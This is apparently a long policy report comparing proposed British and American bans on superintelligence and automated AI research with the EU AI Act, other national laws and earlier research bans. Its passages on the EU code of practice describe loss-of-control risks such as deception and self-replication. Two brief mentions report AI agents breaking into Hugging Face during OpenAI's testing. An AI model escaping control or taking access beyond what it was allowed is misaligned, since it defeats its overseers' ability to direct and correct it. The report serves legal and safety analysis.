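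OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI emphasised that "people still set our research priorities", but this covers only objectives and agenda, while the British test also covers designs and methods. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, but rescuing a stuck agent is different from approving its next method. If the intern planned several rounds of experiments by itself, a manager's approval of the original task would probably not be enough, though approval of each new plan would be.

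Under the British draft, OpenAI's work towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, could be unlawful well before that date. The draft defines automated research as the objective of enabling AI systems to do research with material autonomy, so a team could break the law by setting out to build such a system, before the system worked and even if people approved every step of building it. Approval makes research lawful only if the laboratory also intends to keep people in charge of the finished system's research.

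Having a person approve every step would not exempt a system from the American bill, at least as the bill's first trait is worded, because the system would still have the capacity to accelerate research.

### Separating AI research from other software

A model that can write a training program for a language model can also write booking software for a hospital, and a developer could hardly remove the first ability without losing the second. The British draft avoids this difficulty by regulating the work a laboratory gives the model. The American bill regulates the ability itself, so it could ban a general coding model that nobody had ever used for AI research.

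Reason argues that "automate" is even broader than "greatly accelerate", because a system might automate research without speeding it up much. A court could limit the word to systems that automate the whole process. That reading would exclude ordinary coding assistants unless they also greatly accelerated research. To decide whether they did, the court would need to know how much they sped it up.

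METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

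In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, reporting that they worked up to 12 times faster with the company's latest internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's extra output does not speed up a company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run to finish.

Earlier estimates of the acceleration were lower. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published figures of at least 1.5 times with Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, partly because it included unreleased models. All these figures may exaggerate the change, since they rely on tasks that are easy to check, and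 the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually slow.

A jury would struggle to decide from this evidence whether a system "greatly" accelerates research. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

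Most of this acceleration would probably be lawful under the British draft. Human researchers remain in control at Anthropic and mainly use AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, so a ban on material autonomy would hold laboratories back less now than in a year or two. But it would also let research keep accelerating as long as people approved each stage. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report criticised the company for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before full automation, and the same criticism applies to clause 14.

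### Cybersecurity, medicine and safety research

Security companies train models to find flaws in software before criminals do. Under the British draft, a model that can break into a network by itself has the cyberattack skill, even if it only ever attacks customers who have paid for a test. Its developer would have to take precautions against making it better at breaking into networks. A model that only reports flaws to an engineer does not have the skill, but the rules could still cover it, because clause 13 also applies to abilities that are likely to transfer to a precursor skill. British defenders might then have weaker tools than foreign attackers.

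Medical AI also poses a risk. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-discovery model to favour toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. People had set the goal, so the model did not design weapons independently in the British sense. But the American trait covers help with weapons design, so a model like this might have it even if its owner only wanted new medicines.

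The money skill is broad. Even a small income can pay for some services, so an automated trading program that chose its own trades might qualify. It would count as independent even if the bank that owned it supplied the capital. Ministers would probably have to set a minimum sum or exempt ordinary trading.

Safety research done by AI has the least protection. The British draft's description of automated AI research includes designing evaluation methods and self-correction mechanisms, which are central to safety work, and Clause 14 has no exemption for research meant to make AI safer. OpenAI hopes its automated researcher will advance both deep learning, the method behind current models, and alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Supporters of the ban could reply that the same discoveries often make AI safer and more capable, as when a model learns to correct its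 own mistakes. A laboratory could still have AI do safety research if people approved the stages, but it would lose some of the speed it hoped would help safety work keep up with other research.

The British drafters anticipated some of these objections:

- An improvement in a skill counts only if a relevant expert would consider it meaningful.
- The manipulation skill excludes persuading people to do things that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression, so a model that persuaded people to sign a petition would not normally qualify.
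- The burden of the precautions must be proportionate to the risk that a developer's work will materially improve a skill.
- Before making the rules, ministers must give Parliament an assessment of the dangers, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the rules go no further than necessary.
- Ministers must review that assessment at least every six months.

These duties would help a hospital that adapted an existing model to read scans, because the risk of improving the model's hacking skills would be tiny. They would help a cybersecurity company much less, since its product is supposed to get better at finding weaknesses. The duty of proportionality also applies only to the precautions in clause 13, not to the ban on automated research in clause 14.

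Six months is a short review interval for British legislation, but if AI is improving at twice its earlier rate, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before. The review would let ministers relax a rule that had proved pointless or tighten one that had become too weak, but a developer might have to change its training process twice a year.

### A narrower law on recursive self-improvement

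Casar wants a separate, "skinny" bill against recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, he said in an interview released on 11 November that the bill would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. His current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

The definition would determine whether the new law affected anyone. In September, Common Dreams reported that Casar was targeting models that build more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Such a ban would not cover current research at Anthropic, and any laboratory could avoid it by having a person make one small decision. If Casar instead reused the phrase "greatly accelerate", the law might ban the tools that laboratories use today. The British test lies between these two and would be a better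 model for the bill if it required meaningful approval.

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI self-improvement, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. They were responding to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The measurements could help Congress decide what "greatly" should mean, but automated AI research would continue while officials collected them.

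## What the EU AI Act and other AI laws prohibit

The bans on superintelligence and automated AI research are still drafts, but the European Union has had prohibitions on AI in force since 2 February 2025. These prohibitions, listed in Article 5 of its AI Act, apply to both companies and public authorities, but they do not include developing AGI. A separate part of the Act lets companies build and sell the most capable models if they manage the risks.

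### The ten prohibited practices

Article 5 listed eight prohibited practices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them in full. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the last two in the table, which apply from 2 December 2026.

| Prohibited practice | Main limits and exceptions |
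|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into decisions they would not otherwise make | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Social scoring, meaning rating people by their behaviour or personality over time | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate |
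| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data |
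| Police use of live facial recognition and similar tools in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | The person's explicit consent |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Cases where national law provides a defence, such as police investigations |

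The legal study *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides the original entries into absolute and relative prohibitions. The ban on scraping faces comes closest to a red line, because no purpose justifies the scraping. The ban on live facial recognition works more like a licence, because police can use the technology for the listed purposes if a judge or an independent authority approves in advance. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply within 24 hours, but if the request is refused, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

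The Act's preamble bases the bans on human dignity, equality, democracy, privacy and other rights (Council of the European Union, 2024). These are reasons to stop people from harming other people with AI. None of the bans in Article 5 deals with a system that escapes its developer's control.

### Purpose and effect instead of capability

Most of the entries in Article 5 ban placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The entry on live facial recognition bans only use, so the article does not stop a company from selling the equipment.

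Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies regardless of how powerful a system is. A police force breaks the law if it uses a small model on a laptop to predict, from a man's personality alone, that he will commit a burglary. But the owner of a model that surpassed every human scientist could use it to design batteries without breaking any rule in Article 5.

The entries on intimate images and child abuse come nearest to banning a capability, because the trouble with an image generator is what it can produce. Lawmakers still decided against it. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation specifies that the ban on this material should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. A provider breaks the law by releasing the system, and only if:

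- producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the system's design or abilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material, so someone who gets such an image by accident does not.

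Some of the wording in the rule about foreseeable results would be useful in a ban on superintelligence. "Without requiring significant technical modification" serves much the same purpose as "can easily be modified" in the first summary of the US bill. The word "reproducible" would be harder to reuse. An official can test an image generator by entering the same request ten times and counting the results, but nobody would want to run such a test for loss of control over a superintelligence.

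The requirement for safeguards would also make such a ban conditional, since a developer who could show adequate safeguards would be free to release the system. If Sobel and ControlAI are right that current methods cannot control a superintelligence, the rule would work as a moratorium until someone invented adequate safeguards.

### How the ban on manipulation works

The entry on manipulation is the one most likely to affect a very capable AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) take it apart into its components. Read together with the text of Article 5, they require an authority to show that:

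1. someone placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it;
2. the system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
3. the aim or the effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made; and
4. the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company would very probably be in breach if it used a chatbot that imitated a pensioner's daughter and persuaded him to send his savings to a stranger. The imitation would be deceptive, he would not otherwise have sent the money, and losing his savings would be a significant financial harm. If he had lost only the price of a coffee, the harm would be too small.

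According to the preamble, it is enough that the harm results from the manipulative practice, so the authority would not have to prove that the company meant to hurt him. This is easier to prove than that the company acted "knowingly", as a typical criminal offence requires, though the preamble makes some allowance for distortions caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably have foreseen.

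Under the guidelines, the ban does not apply to lawful persuasion or to manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. A system more persuasive than any human could therefore lawfully sell products, provided it used only honest arguments. The British superintelligence bill's precautions against manipulation would apply earlier, during training.

The guidelines take more than 130 pages to explain the original eight practices. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises in *Prohibited practices* that each situation still needs its own assessment. A ban on superintelligence would probably need at least as much explanation, since nobody has seen superintelligence, while social scoring and emotion recognition are fairly familiar.

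### Why AGI research falls outside the Act

The EU AI Act, as reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers all research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. According to the preamble, the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

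The second exemption would cover training an AGI, even if the company planned to sell it, because training is development that happens before the system is put on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it ends when the company releases the system or puts it into service.

A company can put an AI system into service just by using it, so keeping a finished product in-house does not necessarily avoid the Act. Automated AI research is harder to classify. Under the preamble, an ordinary AI system remains subject to the Act even when it is used for research. A system built solely to do research may be exempt, although lawyers could dispute whether a company's product development counts as scientific. A laboratory could more easily claim an exemption for a dedicated automated researcher than for the general chatbot its programmers use to write code. The British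 bill, however, would be more likely to prohibit the dedicated researcher than the chatbot.

The Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses, whoever carries them out. A private contractor that built an AGI solely for a defence ministry would be outside the Act. If the contractor also sold it to hospitals, the hospital version would have to comply, but the ministry's use would remain exempt.

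### Models with systemic risk

The EU regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that companies build with them. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that runs on such models. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models rather than with people, so the category has no fixed relation to AGI.

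Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, which can be before training has finished. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add models below the threshold to the category. The provider then has to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
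- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

A provider that does all this properly may release a model of any ability.

The Act's preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and AI that autonomously improves other AI among the possible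 sources.

Signatories must decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and describe the levels in terms of what a model can do. They then evaluate the model and go ahead with developing, releasing or using it only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withdraw it.

This is the closest the EU comes to a red line on AGI research, because it can require a company to stop during development. But the company chooses the level of acceptable risk, much as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework, and may continue once new safeguards reduce the risk. EU officials can read the company's framework and challenge it, which is the main improvement over a purely private promise.

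Signing the code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory is obeying the law, though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

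The Commission can also act against an individual model under Article 93 of the Act. If an evaluation leads to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with these requests.

However, a withdrawal would remove the model only from the EU market, and the provider could keep developing it in California. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission's power would have been little use against the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing.

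### Fines and enforcement

A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025). The maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%. In each case the limit is the higher of the two figures, except for smaller businesses, which the Act treats more leniently. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice and €600 million for neglecting its duties on a model. Member states may set further penalties, including criminal ones.

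National authorities enforce most of Article 5. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give them access to its system. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company cooperate. For the company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

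The Act has little enforcement record because it has not been enforceable for long. The original bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules on penalties followed six months later, and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The preamble to the 2026 regulation also mentions delays in setting up national authorities. The AI Office must now publish its decisions on prohibited practices in the systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty.

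A gap in the list mattered in late 2025, when users got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people. Article 5 then had no entry on such images, and the Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

### Adding AGI to Article 5

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs changing. Campaigners could use this review to propose a ban on superintelligence, but the Commission could not adopt one by itself. It can change the compute threshold for systemic risk, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments. It has no such power over Article 5, so Parliament and the Council would have to pass an amendment.

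EU lawmakers have just shown that they can add a prohibition quickly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no new prohibitions. The Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, and the regulation was law by the end of July. Lawmakers had wanted a ban on nudification apps since the Grok scandal, and Parliament refused to give way on it in the negotiations, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. In comments collected in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

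A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to pass, because superintelligence does not exist yet and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. With Grok, everyone could see what it had done, and few respectable businesses wanted to defend it. The EU was also loosening other AI rules. The regulation that added the two bans postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticised this delay to important safeguards.

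Adding a line to the list would not be enough either. Lawmakers would have to make at least three other changes:

- They would have to ban development, because the acts in Article 5 begin only when a system is on the market or in service.
- They would have to cover models as well as systems, or a company could train a superintelligent model and argue that it had not yet built a system.
- They would have to narrow both research exemptions, which would otherwise protect most of the work they wanted to stop.

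EU lawmakers could do little about the AI Act's military exclusion, because it rests on the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. An EU ban could bind a company in Paris building a superintelligence to sell, but probably not the French armed forces.

The EU's legal authority for the ban might also be challenged. Lawmakers based most of the AI Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows them to harmonise national laws to support the single market. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a directive against tobacco advertising because parts of it did too little to improve that market. The court later upheld a ban on selling snus, a form of oral tobacco, because different national rules on it were already disrupting trade. A ban on selling superintelligence would resemble the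 snus case. A ban on developing it in a laboratory is less directly connected to trade, although lawmakers could argue that laboratories would otherwise move to whichever member state had the weakest rules.

### Whether a member state could act alone

If the Netherlands banned superintelligence without waiting for the rest of the EU, a developer would probably point to the first paragraph of the AI Act's preamble, according to which member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises it. The Act allows member states to pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, for example, and to give workers better protection against AI used by employers, but it does not authorise them to ban AGI.

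The Dutch government could reasonably defend the ban as it applies to development. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create rules, and the Act exempts research and development done before a system is marketed. If the EU has not regulated an activity, a member state normally may. The government could add that superintelligence threatens national security, though the Court of Justice has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking security. The government would have to show that the ban was necessary and that a milder measure would not be enough.

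A Dutch ban on selling or using superintelligence would be harder to defend legally, because the Act harmonises rules on those activities. Article 114 lets a state ask the Commission to approve stricter rules only if they are based on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and address a problem specific to that state. The second condition would be hard to meet, because superintelligence would threaten every country at once. The government would probably also have to send its draft to the Commission and wait at least three months before adopting it, as EU law requires for national technical rules.

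In September 2025, Italy passed its own AI law, which made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes without the depicted person's consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. Member states have wide freedom under ordinary criminal law to punish people for harming someone with AI-made material, so the Italian law is little evidence of whether they could forbid the making of a particular kind of AI.

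### Laws outside the EU

No country appears to forbid the development of AGI as such, and neither the British nor the American bill against superintelligence has passed. The other main AI laws require companies to disclose, assess or label things, and most let developers decide whether to build a more capable model.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so SB 53 covers more of what happens inside a laboratory than the EU's bans do. The law does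 not prohibit any model, but it does prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York nearly enacted a similar ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on deployment and follows California's model of published plans and incident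 reports.

Even the original New York ban would have applied only to deployment, so a developer could have trained an AGI and kept it for research. Its removal still matters for the federal proposals because two of the states most willing to regulate AI considered a general ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and neither has one in force.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires operators to label AI-generated content and to take extra care with "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices and loan decisions. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The Act has no equivalent of Article 5 of the EU AI Act, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would not deter a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power.

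China has stricter rules on what AI may produce. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that undermines state power or national unity, among other things. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. Like the EU Act, they do not cover companies and institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

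China controls some research at an earlier stage. Under trial rules in force since December 2023, institutions must submit certain projects to an ethics committee and then to a second review by outside experts. These include projects to develop highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk. A project to build an AGI might need approval if its developers intended the system for such situations. The reviewers could refuse a particular project, but the rules do not ban AGI itself.

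## Earlier bans on research: cloning, embryos, biological and nuclear weapons

No country has banned AGI, but governments have restricted other research for decades, and both supporters and critics of an AI ban cite the results. Four of those restrictions each use a different method: a time limit, a ban on a result, a ban on a purpose, and control of a scarce material. A Chinese prosecution illustrates late enforcement, and an American funding pause illustrates disputed definitions.

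| Restriction | What officials measure | Whom they have to watch | Commercial stakes | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day limit on embryo research, UK | Days of growth, or a visible change in the embryo | 18 licensed projects | Small | No known breach |
| Human reproductive cloning, UK | Placing a cloned embryo in a woman | About 100 fertility clinics | Very small | No confirmed case |
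| Gene-edited babies, China | Placing an edited embryo in a woman | Many clinics and laboratories | Small so far | Broken by 2018 |
| Biological weapons, worldwide | Purpose, judged partly by type and quantity | Governments and thousands of laboratories | Small for weapons, large for medicine | Broken by the Soviet Union |
| Gain-of-function funding, US | Expected effect of an experiment on a virus | Laboratories with federal grants | Small | Largely, but scientists disputed its scope |
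| Private nuclear weapons work, US | Enriched uranium and plutonium | A few producers and users | Small for weapons, large for electricity | No known private bomb |

### The 14-day limit on embryos

In 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine fertility treatment and embryo research. Its 1984 report recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and Parliament made the limit law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that researchers must stop sooner if the primitive streak appears. The streak is a groove that marks the start of the process that forms the body's main tissues, and at about this point an embryo can no longer split into twins.

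The committee also considered when an embryo might feel pain. It did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on day 14, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). Warnock wanted a limit that was easy to enforce. "Everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records," she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. A 14-day limit does not loosen as methods improve, unlike a limit on computing power.

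Researchers need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and must show a clear stopping point and records that inspectors can audit. Growing an embryo past the limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics counted 18 licensed projects and 12 clinics that actively recruit donors. Patients donated only 675 embryos in 2019. Donors must consent to a specific project, so a scientist would struggle to obtain embryos outside the system.

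The council's reviews found no study, in any country, that had grown a human embryo past day 14. This does not rule out a secret breach, since nobody would publish an illegal experiment. But scientists gain little from discoveries they cannot publish, while an AI company could profit from a secret model by using it internally.

For its first 25 years, the limit also barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for more than five or six days when Parliament adopted it. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller University grew embryos for about two weeks. Researchers now destroy embryos because the law requires it, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports growing calls for an extension. The regulator, the HFEA, recommended a longer limit in 2024, and BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports the proposed limit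 as 28 days.

Only Parliament can make that change. HFEA minutes (2026) mention two government bills of interest to the regulator, but neither is about embryo research. The Nuffield Council planned to publish its own review in autumn 2026, and its *Public dialogue* asked people to consider three possible approaches to the rule. In a 2017 YouGov poll, 48% of respondents favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it unchanged and 10% wanted to ban embryo research.

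Some opponents fear that extending the 14-day limit once would make the next extension harder to resist. Others see the limit as a point at which to stop and decide whether to go further. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to relax the country's law and let scientists create embryos for research, but it kept the 14-day limit, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

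A ban on superintelligence would at first resemble the 14-day rule, because it would forbid something nobody can yet do. If developers came close to building superintelligence, pressure to relax the ban would grow, and the regulator might also favor relaxing it. The pause in the American bill, by contrast, would stop profitable work on its first day.

Scientists can also now study later development without an embryo, by growing stem cells into structures that copy parts of one. Some closely resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. British embryo law does not clearly cover these structures. The Nuffield Council opposes treating them as embryos, and notes that interpreting the law in a similar way has effectively halted this research in Australia. It would instead forbid placing them in a womb. According to BioNews' *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, it would also forbid developing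 any that can feel pain or be aware. That last rule raises the same difficulty as a capability test for superintelligence, since scientists might not know that a structure could feel pain until they had made it.

### Human reproductive cloning

On 15 November 2001, the High Court ruled that the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did not cover cloned embryos. The Act defined embryos by fertilisation, but scientists clone an embryo by replacing an egg's nucleus with one from another cell. The fertility regulator, the HFEA, therefore could not block reproductive cloning by refusing a licence. Parliament banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks later.

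The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Higher courts later decided that the 1990 Act had already covered cloned embryos. The episode still shows the risk of defining a banned thing by the method scientists currently use to make it. An AI law that defined superintelligence as a large neural network could fail in the same way.

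The UK's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman but left the related research lawful. In 2004, the fertility regulator, the HFEA, licensed a team in Newcastle to create cloned embryos for stem-cell research. Prosecutors did not have to judge how close a laboratory was to cloning a person, because the offence occurred only when an embryo was transferred. A birth would also have provided strong evidence, since a genetic test could match the child to the person cloned. The company Clonaid announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced proof. Demand for reproductive cloning was also small, because most infertile couples had other treatments.

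Parliament repealed the 2001 Act in October 2009 in favour of a broader rule. Clinics may now place only a "permitted" embryo in a woman, meaning one that comes from a fertilised egg, has unaltered DNA and contains no added cells. New techniques are therefore illegal until Parliament allows them. It has allowed a treatment that prevents serious mitochondrial disease, and eight children had been born after it by July 2025. The American bill's charter system would work similarly for advanced AI.

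Banning only the result makes sense for cloning because a cloned embryo in a dish cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory. But an AI system can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### He Jiankui's prosecution

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese guidelines had prohibited implanting such embryos since 2003, but no criminal offence specifically covered the act. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China added a specific offence to its criminal law in 2021.

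He Jiankui's prosecution probably discouraged imitators, but it came after the gene-edited babies were born. His experiment had required only a small team, widely available gene-editing tools and couples willing to take part, and the authorities acted after he had made his work public. A developer who broke an AI ban might have no reason to announce it.

In July 2026 Japan also passed penalties, effective a year later, for placing gene-edited embryos in a womb, but it left basic research lawful under ministerial oversight, according to UA.News' *Japonia wprowadzi kary za reprodukcyjną edycję genomu*.

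### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits its members never to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes (text reproduced in acts.co.za, *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, 1993*, 1993). The drafters could not ban the microbes outright because doctors need them to develop vaccines. A laboratory can justify keeping a few vials of anthrax for that work, but it could hardly justify keeping a tonne.

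Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* makes the same conduct a crime, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The Act includes search powers and rules on company offences. A later amendment extended it to acts by British people abroad, as Better Regulation's *Extraterritorial application of biological weapons offences* explains. Irish law is more explicit about the required state of mind. Under the *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (2011), the Law Reform Commission's revised text of the Irish statute, it is a crime to knowingly develop an agent for a hostile purpose. Storing or transferring one is a crime even if the person is only reckless about that purpose.

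Chemical weapons law likewise treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless their owner intends them only for permitted purposes, such as peaceful ones. The Government of Montserrat's *The Chemical Weapons OT Order 2005* (2005) reproduces the British version. The British AI bill borrows the word "precursor", but its offence of automated AI research has no exception for peaceful purposes. Such an exception would make the offence unworkable, because AI companies say they want AGI for medicine, science and business, and most of them probably mean it. A system that escaped human control would be dangerous whatever its makers intended.

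The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

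The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared inspections would expose its companies' secrets. AI companies would probably object to inspectors for the same reason.

### Gain-of-function research

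Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Scientists complained that the pause also covered routine work, such as adapting a virus to mice for vaccine tests, and officials exempted some projects. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

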